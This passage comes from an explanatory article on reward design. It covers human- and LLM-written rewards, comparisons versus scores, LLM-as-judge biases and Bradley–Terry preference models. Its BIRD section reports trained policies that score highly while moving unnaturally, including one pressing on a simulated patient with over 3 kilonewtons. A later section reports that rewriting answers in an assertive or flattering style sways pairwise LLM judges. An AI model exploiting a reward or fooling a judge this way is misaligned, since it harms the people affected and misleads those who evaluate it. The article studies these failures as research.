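Changing the learning algorithm had a similar effect. Booth and colleagues tested 107 rewards with four algorithms. Five of the six correlations between algorithms lay between −0.08 and 0.13, and the sixth was 0.25. A designer who adjusts a reward until the robot behaves well is therefore partly fitting it to one algorithm and its settings, which the paper calls overfitting. If researchers later use the same reward to compare algorithms, the comparison favors the algorithm the designer used. Booth and colleagues recommend defining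 the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as an adjustable part of the learning method.

### What thirty experts wrote

Booth and colleagues then gave the task to 30 people from four American research universities. Most were PhD students, and all had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research, or passed a course that covered it in depth. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings while thinking aloud. The corners with food and water changed whenever a participant trained a new agent, and the reward was supposed to work for all 12 arrangements. The first 12 participants struggled with a 6 × 6 grid, so the other 18 used a 4 × 4 one.

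Ninety-seven per cent of participants shaped the reward, even though any of the available algorithms could learn from the plain metric, entered as 0, 0, 1, 1. Participants tried about four different rewards on average.

The researchers checked each submitted reward by computing its best policy and comparing that policy's score on the metric with the best possible score. Of the 30 rewards, 25 (83 per cent) passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 (47 per cent) passed when they were in opposite corners. A participant whose last few maps were easy may never have seen their reward fail.

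In some form, 83 per cent of participants ranked the four states from best to worst and assigned numbers to match. Participant 25 gave 1 for being fed and not thirsty and −1 for being hungry and thirsty. This participant considered thirst worse than hunger, so they gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty and −0.35 for being fed but thirsty. In Booth and colleagues' order, the reward is [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0].

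These rewards rank single moments sensibly. But the algorithm adds them up, and a rough estimate shows how that goes wrong on the hardest 4 × 4 map, where the water is nine steps from the food. The estimate assumes that an agent that keeps drinking is never thirsty, and that an agent looking for food turns back as soon as it becomes thirsty. It leaves out discounting and the few extra steps at either end of the journey.

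Staying at the water earns 0.3 a step. An agent that sets out for the food has ten steps on average before thirst strikes. It often gets thirsty on the way, so the average number of these steps that it spends walking is

$$\frac{1 - 0.9^9}{0.1} \approx 6.13.$$

That leaves 3.87 steps for eating. The agent then walks back for another 6.13 steps, hungry and thirsty. Its average reward per step is

$$\frac{6.13(0.3) + 3.87(1.0) + 6.13(-1.0)}{16.13} \approx -0.03.$$

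The agent loses more reward on the walk back than it gains from the meals. Booth and colleagues found that the best policy for this reward is to stay at the water and drink indefinitely, which means never eating. The table gives the same estimate for the plain metric and for another participant's reward.

| | Plain metric | Participant 25 | Participant 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 | −0.05 |
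| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Fed, thirsty | 1 | −0.35 | 0.5 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average per step, staying at the water | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Average per step, going for food nine steps away | 0.24 | −0.03 | 0.41 |

Participant 23's reward also keeps the agent at the water on this map. If the food is three steps away, going for it earns about 0.67 a step by the same estimate, so the agent eats. This agrees with Booth and colleagues, who found the reward valid for adjacent corners but not for opposite ones. Participant 23 was among the 30 per cent who noticed that rewards accumulate, and remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would encourage the agent to stay at the water, but still included one.

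Overfitting occurred here too. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid on the easy maps, 15 had also tried a reward that did much better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. With one of these algorithms, a rejected reward kept agents fed for 138,092 of about a million training steps, compared with 1,031 for the reward that the same participant submitted. This test is lenient, because a participant counts even if only one rejected reward did much better under only one algorithm.

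Most of the participants were students who spent an hour on a toy problem, whereas professional designers on a robotics project have more time. But the participants' task was also easier in some ways, because they had an exact metric, had only four numbers to choose, and didn't have to work out which attributes mattered. Most of them judged single states reasonably well, but they had trouble turning those judgements into numbers that would still make sense when added up over 200 steps.

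### What people without training wrote

Non-experts can sometimes write rewards about as well as they can state goals. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, recruited 30 people online, 21 of whom had never taken a course on AI. Half of the participants watched simulated behaviour and wrote objectives to reproduce it. The tasks were moving a suitcase around a workspace, stacking blocks, and driving a passenger in a battery-powered car.

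Each person stated the objective for each task in two ways. They gave a goal by selecting the facts that should be true at the end. They gave a reward by filling in a grid with points for taking a particular action while a particular fact was true, such as 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase.

Of the 45 rewards, 21 were correct, compared with only 8 of the 45 goals, although Rani and colleagues had expected goals to be easier. People often included a fact that was true earlier but not at the end, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase" when the robot had already put it down. In a follow-up with five people, the videos showed when each fact stopped being true, and 11 of 15 goals and 10 of 15 rewards were correct. In another version, 15 people assigned points to facts without reference to actions, and got 10 of 15 right with each method.

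People still preferred goals. Rewards took them about 1.8 times as long to write as goals, and they rated the workload of writing rewards at 12.7 out of 20, compared with 9.4 for goals. The other half of the participants read a finished objective and picked the matching behaviour from three videos. They were right 93 per cent of the time for goals and 91 per cent for rewards.

This is better than Booth and colleagues' results might suggest, but the tasks were easier. Each had six or seven facts and four or five actions, nothing happened by chance, and the robot could not get stuck in a loop. Participants saw the desired run first and had to reproduce only that run. The experts in Hungry Thirsty needed one reward for 12 maps, and the agent became thirsty at random. The difference between the two studies fits Ratner and colleagues' earlier finding that people write better rewards when they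 can consider one environment at a time. Even on the easier tasks, more than half of the rewards in the main study were wrong.

### Reward code from language models

Language models can now carry out much of the loop. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a short description of a robot task and the source code of the simulator, without any reward that came with it. Their system then works as follows:

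1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions as computer programs.
2. The system trains a policy with each one that runs.
3. It scores the policies with the task metric and keeps the reward that produced the best one.
4. GPT-4 receives that reward, with a summary of how each of its terms changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

Each search has five rounds. The summary helps because the metric alone does not show which term caused a low score. Leaving out the summary reduced the average score on nine tasks by 28.6 per cent.

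Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with ten kinds of simulated robot. Its rewards beat those written by human experts on 83 per cent of the tasks. Some of its best rewards were negatively correlated with the human ones. When Eureka started from a human reward, it improved even poor ones. Ma and colleagues suggest that people generally know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them into a reward. The experts in Hungry Thirsty also had trouble combining quantities into a reward.

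But Eureka's advantage may depend on the training set-up. Eureka chose its rewards by training with the same algorithm and settings that Ma and colleagues used for the final comparison. Those settings suited the human rewards, but Eureka could test up to 80 candidate rewards with them in each search. In Hungry Thirsty, the rankings of rewards agreed little across settings, so it isn't clear that Eureka's rewards would still do better than the human ones with a different learner.

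Eureka also needs someone to supply the task metric. In one experiment, a person watched a simulated humanoid learning to run and typed corrections in place of the automatic summary. Ma and colleagues asked 20 people to compare the resulting gait with the one produced by Eureka's best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the gait shaped with human feedback, although it was slower. The metric measured speed adequately, but people also cared about stability.

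Later systems differ in how they judge policies and search for rewards. In REvolve, people compare videos of two policies, and the system uses their choices to give each policy a rating similar to a chess player's. In RDA, a vision model scores frames from a video. CARD saves training time by first checking whether a new reward ranks earlier successful runs above failed ones.

Designers tested these systems on different tasks and with different language models, so it was hard to tell which ideas worked. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, introduced the BIRD benchmark, which puts 14 methods into a common framework. The researchers compared six of them on simulated tasks from four collections. Each search trained 40 policies, except for CARD's, which trained four. A version of REvolve that used the benchmark's score instead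 of human judges did best on three of the four collections. No other method was consistently better than the rest.

The researchers also tested 30 individual design choices, and only four clearly helped: evaluating each policy at the point in training where it earned the most under its own reward, summarising the feedback, judging candidates by task success, and giving the language model the last four turns of the exchange. Most of the more elaborate ideas, including many of the researchers' own, made no clear difference. They tried 24 combinations of mostly simple choices and found a method that outranked all but one of the published systems, and a variant that outranked them all.

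The language model still works by trial and error. In one round on a button-pressing task, it wrote eight rewards that all passed the code checks, but the success rates of the resulting policies ranged from 0 to 89 per cent. Later rounds did not generally bring the rewards closer to the benchmarks' own rewards, and closeness to those barely predicted how well a policy scored.

### High scores and strange movements

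Two of the researchers watched 257 clips of trained policies and rated whether each robot had completed its task. For most clips, they also rated whether it had moved as they expected. On walking and crawling tasks for a humanoid robot, 9 of 67 clips earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's reward. The raters judged all nine unnatural, with the robot flailing frantically. To find out whether the training was at fault, the researchers wrote two simple policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned a comparable reward. The benchmark's human-written reward did not require anything that most people would recognise as walking.

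Another policy learned to scratch an itch for a simulated patient. It scored well on the benchmark's reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

The study provides little evidence about how common such behaviour is, because it had only two raters, both of whom co-wrote the paper. Their ratings correlated less for naturalness (0.54) than for completion (0.83). They rated 75 clips as largely complete and 11 of those as very unnatural, so most of the successes looked at least passable. The force on the patient's arm was measured, though, so it does not depend on the ratings.

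Task completion is also hard to judge from video. On simple manipulation tasks, the raters' judgements of completion had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark's score. On tasks that involved assisting a patient, the correlation was only 0.36, partly because the raters often could not tell whether the tool was touching its target. A language model that judged the same kind of footage differed most from the benchmark on the best policies, where distinguishing good from very good matters most in a search. The researchers recommend giving such models measurements like speed as well as pictures.

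Automation has made the repetitive part of reward design much easier. The main BIRD experiments ran about 1,500 searches with around 200,000 calls to language models, far more revision than a team could do by hand. But someone still has to decide that the force on a patient's arm matters, make sure the system measures it, and set a limit. Otherwise, a better search may only find behaviour that scores higher and still hurts the patient. The BIRD paper predicts that the gap between scores and natural behaviour will widen as these methods improve, unless the objective or the feedback includes naturalness.

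## Why a comparison asks less of the judge than a score

A person comparing the force readings from two runs of the itch-scratching robot doesn't need to choose a limit in newtons to say that the gentler run was better. To score either run out of ten, the same person must decide how many points to deduct for a sore arm, and that decision has to be consistent with every other score they give.

### What each score has to agree with

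To score the delivery robot's runs while it is still learning, a judge has to decide what earns a 4 and what earns a 7, and can't do that sensibly without knowing how good and how bad the runs can get. Early in training, nearly every run is poor. Giving them all a 1 doesn't show which ones to build on, but spreading them over the whole scale leaves no room for higher scores when the robot improves. A judge who only has to say which of two runs is better doesn't need to know how good or bad other runs can be.

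Even a judge who knows the range faces a conflict between sensitivity and consistency. Training improves a policy in small steps, so the judge needs to give different scores to runs that differ only slightly. But the finer the distinctions, the harder it is to give the same run the same score twice. Coarse grades are easier to repeat, but a small improvement often leaves the grade unchanged, so the robot isn't rewarded for it.

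For example, suppose one run is really worth 0.1 points more than another, and the judge's scores for any given run vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the judge scores the two runs on different days, the probability that the better run gets the higher score is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{2}\times 1}\right) \approx 0.53,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is hardly better than tossing a coin. Now suppose that most of the variation comes from the judge's mood, which is strict on some days and lenient on others, and that only 0.1 points of it are specific to the run. When the judge watches the runs side by side, the mood affects both equally and drops out. The probability of picking the better run rises to $\Phi(0.1/(\sqrt{2}\times 0.1)) \approx 0.76$.

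The judge's mood would affect two scores from one sitting in the same way too, but a reward learned from scores has to combine scores from many sittings and usually many judges. Comparing doesn't correct errors that affect only one of the runs, so a judge who fails to notice a bump will misjudge that run by either method.

### What two runs have in common

A comparison can also reduce the number of things the judge has to weigh. If the value of a run is a weighted sum of its features, the difference between runs $a$ and $b$ is

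$$V(a) - V(b) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,\big[f_i(a) - f_i(b)\big].$$

Any feature that has the same value in both runs contributes zero, whatever its weight.

Suppose ten features of a delivery matter. Runs A and B use the same energy, make the same noise, and have the same number of bumps, sudden stops, blocked doorways, wall scuffs, dropped parcels and wrong turns. They differ only in the other two features. Run A takes 40 seconds and keeps its distance from everyone, while run B takes 34 seconds but spends two of them within half a metre of a person. If $w_{\text{time}}$ and $w_{\text{close}}$ are the costs of a second of delay and a second of closeness, then

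$$V(A) - V(B) = 2\,w_{\text{close}} - 6\,w_{\text{time}}.$$

Run A is better if a second of closeness is worse than three seconds of delay. The judge has to weigh only this one pair of features, out of the 45 possible pairs among the ten. To score either run, the judge would have to take all ten features into account.

Features that are the same in both runs cancel out even if nobody has thought of them. If both runs wear down the floor polish equally, the polish can't affect which run is better. This helps because people overlook many of their own objectives, as Bond and colleagues found.

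How much easier a comparison is than a score depends on the pair. If two runs differ in all ten features, the judge may have to weigh all ten, as with a score, unless one run is at least as good in every respect. Clips from two different policies usually differ in many ways. Ratner and colleagues' method of writing weights for one map at a time had the same limit.

### When a shared feature still matters

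The cancellation also depends on the features contributing separately. Suppose a close pass is worse when the robot carries a heavier parcel, so that a run's total cost is

$$T + mC,$$

where $T$ is the time in seconds, $m$ is the parcel's weight in kilograms, and $C$ is the number of seconds the robot spends close to a person. Run A still costs 40. Run B costs $34 + 2m$, which is 36 with a parcel of 1 kg and 44 with a parcel of 5 kg. Run B is therefore better with the light parcel and run A with the heavy one, although in each case both runs carry the same weight.

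A judge who can see the parcel may find both comparisons easy, but a preference between two runs with light parcels doesn't reveal the right exchange rate for heavy ones. A statistical model that assumes a simple weighted sum will apply the wrong rate to the heavy parcels. If the clip doesn't show what the robot is carrying, the judge can't compare the runs reliably.

### The limits of absolute judgement

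People are poor at judging items one at a time. In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), George Miller reviewed experiments in which people heard a single tone and had to identify which one it was from a known set. Most listeners could do this without mistakes for only about six pitches, although people can hear far smaller differences in pitch when two tones are played in succession.

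*Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) proposed that people do absolute identification tasks without a lasting internal scale, by judging each item against the one before it. If so, someone who scores a series of clips is already comparing each clip with whichever one happened to come just before it.

### Seven tasks, two kinds of question

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) measured the difference on everyday judgements. They ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, with 100 workers in each. They randomly assigned each worker either to answer questions with numbers or to see the same questions in pairs and choose which had the larger answer. For example, some workers estimated the distance between two American cities, while others saw two such pairs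 of cities and chose the pair that was farther apart.

To measure both versions the same way, the researchers turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger. They counted a tie as half an error.

| Task | Error, comparing | Error, from scores | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating taglines for a product | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
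| Estimating areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Estimating ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Estimating distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Identifying piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Rating the relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing led to fewer errors than scoring on every task. The difference was largest for distances, where the order derived from workers' numbers was wrong 46 per cent of the time, not much better than guessing. The taglines and search results had no correct answers, so their "errors" are disagreements between workers. These two tasks are also the most like judging a robot's behaviour or a chatbot's reply, and their differences were fairly small, at 2 and 5 percentage points.

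The times are for a whole task, and the comparison version required fewer answers because it grouped the questions into pairs. If each question appeared in one pair, comparing two distances took about 10.5 seconds and estimating one took about 19. The spelling task had a similar saving per answer. But on four of the other tasks the two methods took roughly the same time per answer, and choosing between two taglines took about 50 seconds, compared with 34 for rating one. Much of the time saved therefore came from giving fewer answers.

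### Why turning scores into comparisons is not the same

Comparisons may work better than scores, even though an order calculated from scores can't contain more information than the scores do. Anyone who has the scores can work out the order, but the order isn't enough to recover the scores. The limit follows from the data-processing inequality, a result in information theory which states that no calculation on a set of data can add information about whatever produced the data.

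But a direct comparison is a new answer to a different question, not a calculation on the scores. The inequality would rule out an advantage for comparisons only if people made them by scoring each item in their heads, exactly as they would have typed it, and reporting which score was larger. Direct comparisons would then have had about the same error rate as the converted scores. Their error rate was lower, so Shah and colleagues concluded that people don't compare this way. Another possibility is that people do form rough values but lose accuracy when they translate them into miles or hertz. Either way, the information is lost before a statistician receives the scores.

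Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020) examined the same question in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, using a statistical test that assumes almost nothing about how people choose. They found a significant difference between direct comparisons and comparisons derived from ratings. They also found no significant change in the relative strength of European football teams between two seasons, so the test doesn't flag every pair of datasets. The test can detect a difference but can't show which kind of answer is more accurate.

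### When scores give better estimates

Fewer errors per answer don't guarantee a better final estimate, because a comparison provides at most one bit of information and a score can provide several. Shah and colleagues therefore worked out how accurately someone could estimate the values of $d$ items from $n$ scores or $n$ comparisons, spread evenly over the items or pairs.

In their model, a score is the item's true value plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma_c$. A comparison reports whether the difference between two true values is positive, after adding noise with standard deviation $\sigma_o$. With enough answers, the best method for scores has a worst-case mean squared error per item of

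$$\frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}.$$

The corresponding error for comparisons lies between

$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}.$$

$\kappa$ is the probability of a right answer multiplied by the probability of a wrong one, for the most unequal pair of items that the model allows. It is never more than 1/4, and is close to zero when people almost always get that pair right.

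All three expressions contain $d/n$, so it cancels when we compare them. Collecting more answers or adding more items doesn't change which bound is lower; only the noise matters. Scores are guaranteed to have the lower worst-case error if

$$\sigma_c^2 < 0.0008\,\kappa\,\sigma_o^2.$$

Comparisons are guaranteed to beat scores if $\sigma_o^2 < \kappa^2\sigma_c^2/5$. Even when $\kappa$ is 1/4, this requires the noise in a comparison to be less than about a ninth of the noise in a score. The guarantee for scores requires their noise to be less than about a seventieth of the noise in a comparison. Most real tasks probably fall between these limits, where the theorem doesn't determine which is better.

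*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) proved that the errors from comparisons and from scores scale alike for a wider class of models that includes Bradley–Terry. The 2014 paper recommends running a small trial of both methods on questions with known answers and measuring the noise.

The 2014 paper also reports a test on real data. The researchers repeatedly drew five workers from each group, estimated the values from their answers, and compared the estimates with the true values after rescaling both to run from −1 to 1. For distances, the mean squared error was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with scores. For piano notes, it was 0.444 with comparisons and 0.508 with scores. For spelling, where the two kinds of answer had similar error rates, scores had the slightly lower mean squared error, 0.350 against 0.358, but the difference was far smaller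 than the variation between repetitions. Comparisons recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks.

### Language models that compare and score

Developers now often use language models as judges, and they too must choose between scores and comparisons. In pointwise judging, the model scores each answer separately, while in pairwise judging it sees two answers and picks the better one.

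*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test with 3,725 pairs of texts, images, videos and other outputs. Three PhD students labelled each pair according to a written criterion, choosing one output or calling it a tie. Six language models matched these labels 18 to 29 percentage points more often when they compared the outputs than when they scored them separately. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched 71.6 per cent of the labels by comparing and 53.3 per cent by scoring.

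The smallest of the six, Gemma-3 4B, dropped from 66.6 to 37.6 per cent. These figures average two versions of the test, one with tied pairs and one without, so random guessing would get about 42 per cent. The model probably fell below chance because it often gave both outputs the same score, which is always wrong when the pair has a winner.

Comparing also helps when the judge works through a list of criteria. In *CriterAlign*, Li, Cvejić and colleagues (2026) had a language model predict which of two programs people preferred. The model was right 60.4 per cent of the time when it was just asked to choose. Accuracy was at most 55.0 per cent with an existing method, in which the model wrote a list of criteria and judged separately whether each program met each one. It rose to 61.8 per cent when the model instead compared the two programs on every criterion. Yes-or-no answers can't separate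 two programs that both meet a criterion, even if one meets it much better.

Both studies tested how well models predicted comparisons that people had made. This is a suitable test for a model that will make comparisons in people's place, but it favours pairwise judging. If people's choices depend partly on length or tone, a judge that shares this bias scores higher because of it.

### When comparing makes style count for more

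In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested how easily style misleads a judge. For each pair of chatbot answers, they found which one a model preferred. They then told another model to rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing the facts. Across four open-weight judges, the rewriting reversed about 35 per cent of the pairwise preferences but only 9 per cent of those based on scores.

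This might be partly because scores are coarse. A judge that gives both answers a 6 hasn't favoured one for its style or for any other reason. When two answers followed their formatting instructions equally well, the models gave them identical scores 85 to 93 per cent of the time. In direct comparisons, the same models declared a tie only 2 to 7 per cent of the time.

But the scores did respond to quality. In another experiment, one answer followed all three formatting instructions and the other broke at least one. Pairwise and pointwise judging both usually identified the better answer. After the worse answer was made more assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially when that answer broke only one or two instructions, while pointwise accuracy stayed about the same.

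Comparisons are easier because the qualities two answers share cancel out, but this can also explain why style sways the judge. When two answers are equally accurate, the judge has to choose by other differences, such as style. Research cited in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that both human and model judges lean more towards length and tone when they compare answers than when they score them. Scores, however, are easier to manipulate with answers designed to fool the judge, according to the same paper's review of earlier work.

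Tripathi and colleagues tested only three kinds of style, and their controlled experiments used formatting rules that a program could check. Their results are therefore strongest for tasks with a clear standard of correctness. For a poem, tone may be part of what the reader wants to judge.

### Order effects and close calls

The order of the answers can also influence a pairwise judge. In tests on search results, *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found that swapping the two results changed about 24 to 45 per cent of verdicts, depending on the model. The remaining verdicts were highly reliable. Li and colleagues also asked for every verdict in both orders and discarded about a third as inconsistent. This raised accuracy slightly but required making each comparison twice.

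In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models compare the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each, in random order. On average, 13.6 per cent of verdicts differed from the model's most common verdict on that pair. Most of this inconsistency came from a few pairs, and the rate for the typical pair was 4 to 6 per cent. When the models scored the answers separately, the average gap within a pair was 0.19 points out of ten for one model and 0.36 for the other.

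Yagubyan concludes that the winner of a pairwise comparison may not be meaningfully better than the loser. The warning is fair, but the study deliberately used closely matched answers. Their average scores were 9.3 and 9.4, which left little room at the top of the scale for a real difference to show.

Comparisons can contradict each other. Tripathi and colleagues found that two Llama 3 models sometimes preferred A to B and B to C, but not A to C. This happened in 7.6 per cent of cases with the larger model and 10.8 per cent with the smaller one. No set of scores can reproduce such a cycle, because scores always put the options in a consistent order, even if it is the wrong one.

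Most of the judges in these studies were small or older models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5, so the gaps may differ for current models.

### Getting the order right and the level wrong

A judge can put items in a sensible order and still give them scores that are all too high. Huang and Zhou (2026) separated ordering from scoring in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*. They had GPT-4o-mini read the titles and abstracts of 232 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. The model scored each paper from 1 to 10 and also compared papers in pairs, with about ten comparisons per paper. The researchers then converted the comparisons into Elo ratings, as used in chess.

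Scoring and comparing ordered the papers about equally well. Their rank correlations with human reviewers' average scores were 0.42 and 0.41. But 97 per cent of the model's scores were between 6 and 8, so with an acceptance threshold of 6, scoring rejected only 4.3 per cent of the papers that reviewers had placed below that line. Comparing rejected 66.4 per cent of them, after the researchers stretched its Elo ratings to fill the whole scale.

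The researchers then repeated the test on all 11,513 papers that reviewers had scored, adjusting each method's threshold to reject the correct share, 59.5 per cent. Scoring now agreed with the reviewers slightly better than comparing, and needed about a quarter as many calls to the model. Agreement beyond chance was still low, at 0.112 for scoring and 0.079 for comparing on a scale where 1 is perfect. Neither method made more correct decisions than rejecting every paper would have.

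Unlike the workers who estimated distances, this model ordered items no better by comparing them than by scoring them. The Elo ratings had seemed more useful mainly because they were spread over the scale, and a simple correction to the scores worked as well. That correction requires someone to know how many papers deserve rejection. Comparisons can't provide this number, because 232 papers can have the same order whether all of them are good or none are.

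## How separate comparisons become one reward function

A reinforcement learning algorithm needs a number for every step of behaviour, but a judge who compares two runs supplies only the name of the better one. Most methods get from such answers to a trained policy in five stages:

1. Choose pairs of items, such as two clips of a robot or two chatbot answers to the same question.
2. Ask people which item in each pair is better.
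3. Find hidden values for the items that make the collected answers as probable as possible.
4. Learn how the values depend on features of the items, in order to predict values for items that nobody has compared.
5. Train a policy to produce items with high predicted values.

A neural network usually does the third and fourth stages at once. According to *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on the subject, almost everyone who trains language models this way reduces each judgement to a chosen and a rejected answer, then fits a Bradley–Terry model to the results.

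### From win rates to hidden values

The Bradley–Terry model gives each item $i$ a positive strength $q_i$, and an item's chance of winning is its share of the combined strength:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{q_i}{q_i + q_j}.$$

Suppose judges prefer run A to run B in 8 of 10 comparisons, and run B to run C in 7 of 10. Strengths of 28, 7 and 3 reproduce both results, because $28/35 = 0.8$ and $7/10 = 0.7$. They also predict that A should beat C $28/31$ of the time, or about 90 per cent, although nobody compared those two.

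This prediction depends on the model's assumption that odds multiply along the chain, so that 4 to 1 and 7 to 3 combine into 28 to 3. Without that assumption, the two results are compatible with A beating C at any rate. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that $n$ items have $n(n-1)/2$ separate win probabilities, but the model describes them with $n-1$ numbers. For three items, it describes three probabilities with two numbers, so any two of the probabilities determine the third.

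Rewards add up over a run, so it is more convenient to work with logarithms. If $u_i = \log q_i$ is the item's hidden value, the same model becomes

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(u_i - u_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is called the logistic function. In the example, A is 1.39 above B and B is 0.85 above C, so A is about 2.23 above C, and $\sigma(2.23)$ is again 0.90.

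This formula can be derived by assuming that judges perceive values imperfectly. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) suppose that each judge adds a personal bias to each item's true value and picks the item with the higher total. If the biases follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the difference between two of them follows a logistic distribution, which gives the Bradley–Terry formula. If they follow a normal distribution, the cumulative normal curve replaces $\sigma$, which gives Thurstone's model. Thurstone's model predicts that A beats C 91 per cent of the time, so the choice of distribution makes little difference here.

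To fit the values, a program minimises the logistic loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(w,\,l)} \log \sigma(u_w - u_l),$$

where each pair $(w, l)$ is one answer, with $w$ the winner and $l$ the loser. An answer adds little to the loss if the winner already has a much higher value, and a lot if the loser does. For A and B alone, with $x$ the gap between them, the loss is $-8\log\sigma(x) - 2\log(1-\sigma(x))$. This is smallest when $\sigma(x) = 0.8$, the observed win rate.

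For clips of a robot, the hidden value is the return $G_\theta$ under a learned reward function, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters:

$$P(\tau^1 \succ \tau^2) = \sigma\big(G_\theta(\tau^1) - G_\theta(\tau^2)\big).$$

One comparison of two clips doesn't show which step the judge disliked. But similar steps occur in many clips, and a kind of step that keeps appearing in the rejected clips ends up with a low reward.

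### How uncertainty adds up

Ten comparisons per pair is not many. If an item wins a share $p$ of $m$ comparisons, the variance of the estimated gap between the two values is roughly

$$\frac{1}{m\,p\,(1-p)}.$$

This gives a variance of 0.63 for the gap between A and B and 0.48 for the gap between B and C. The two sets of answers are independent, so the variance of the gap between A and C is the sum, 1.10. A 95 per cent interval for that gap runs from about 0.2 to 4.3, so A's chance of beating C could be from 54 to 99 per cent. A is probably better than C, but the estimate of 90 per cent is imprecise.

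Ten direct comparisons of A and C would give an estimate no more precise than the chain does. If A's true win rate is 90 per cent, the variance of the direct estimate would be about 1.14, because each answer adds little information when nearly all the answers are the same. Combining the direct comparisons with the chain would halve the variance, to 0.56.

Electrical resistances combine in the same way, adding up along a chain and falling when there is a second route between two points. The analogy holds for whole networks of comparisons. In *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, Han, Luo and Xu (2026) proved a bound on the error in the estimated gap between any two items. One part of the bound depends on the electrical resistance between the items when each compared pair is treated as a resistor. The other part shrinks as the whole network becomes better connected.

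### Which pairs to compare

The comparison graph is the network of items and compared pairs. It has to be connected, meaning that a chain of compared pairs leads from any item to any other. Suppose judges only compare deliveries on the same floor, first or second. Adding 100 to the value of every first-floor delivery then changes no predicted answer, so the data can't show which floor's deliveries are better.

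Even if the graph is connected, the best estimate may not be finite. If A had beaten B in all ten comparisons, a larger gap would always have fitted the answers better, so the best estimate would have been infinite. Ford's 1957 theorem, which Fang and colleagues describe, gives the exact condition for a unique finite estimate: however the items are divided into two groups, each group must contain an item that has beaten an item in the other. In practice, people often avoid the problem by adding a penalty for extreme values.

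The accuracy of the estimated rewards also depends on the shape of the graph. Suppose there are 1,000 runs and 999 compared pairs, each compared equally often and with equally even results. If the pairs form a single chain, the estimated gap between the runs at the two ends has 999 times the variance of one link. If judges instead compare all the other runs with one reference run, any two of those runs are two links apart, and the variance is at most twice that of one link. But the reference has to be of middling quality, because the answers carry little information if nearly every run beats it.

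In their paper on estimation from pairwise comparisons, Shah and colleagues bounded the error for any connected graph. With $d$ items and enough comparisons $n$, the expected total squared error in the values is at most

$$C\,\frac{d}{\lambda_2\,n}.$$

Here $C$ depends on the noise and on how far apart the values can be. The number $\lambda_2$, an eigenvalue of a matrix that describes the graph, is small when the graph has a bottleneck. Comparing every pair, or comparing every other item with one reference item, keeps the error proportional to $d^2/n$, and no graph scales better. An expander, a graph in which each item has only a few links but every group of items is well connected to the rest, scales equally well. Expanders are more practical than full graphs, which need at least one comparison for every pair.

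The worst-case error grows at least as fast as $d^3/n$ both in a chain and in a "barbell", where two groups are thoroughly compared within themselves but joined by a single pair. A company could easily produce a barbell by giving two teams of judges separate batches of clips linked by only one pair. Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019), in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, found that once each pair has been compared often enough, the relative error of the best method scales with the square root of the graph's overall resistance, apart from logarithmic factors.

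### What more comparisons cannot settle

No graph of comparisons fixes the zero point, because adding the same number to every value leaves all the gaps unchanged. This is why Huang and Zhou couldn't tell from comparisons how many papers deserved rejection. Most methods choose a zero by convention. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, for instance, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) picked an arbitrary point and set its reward to zero.

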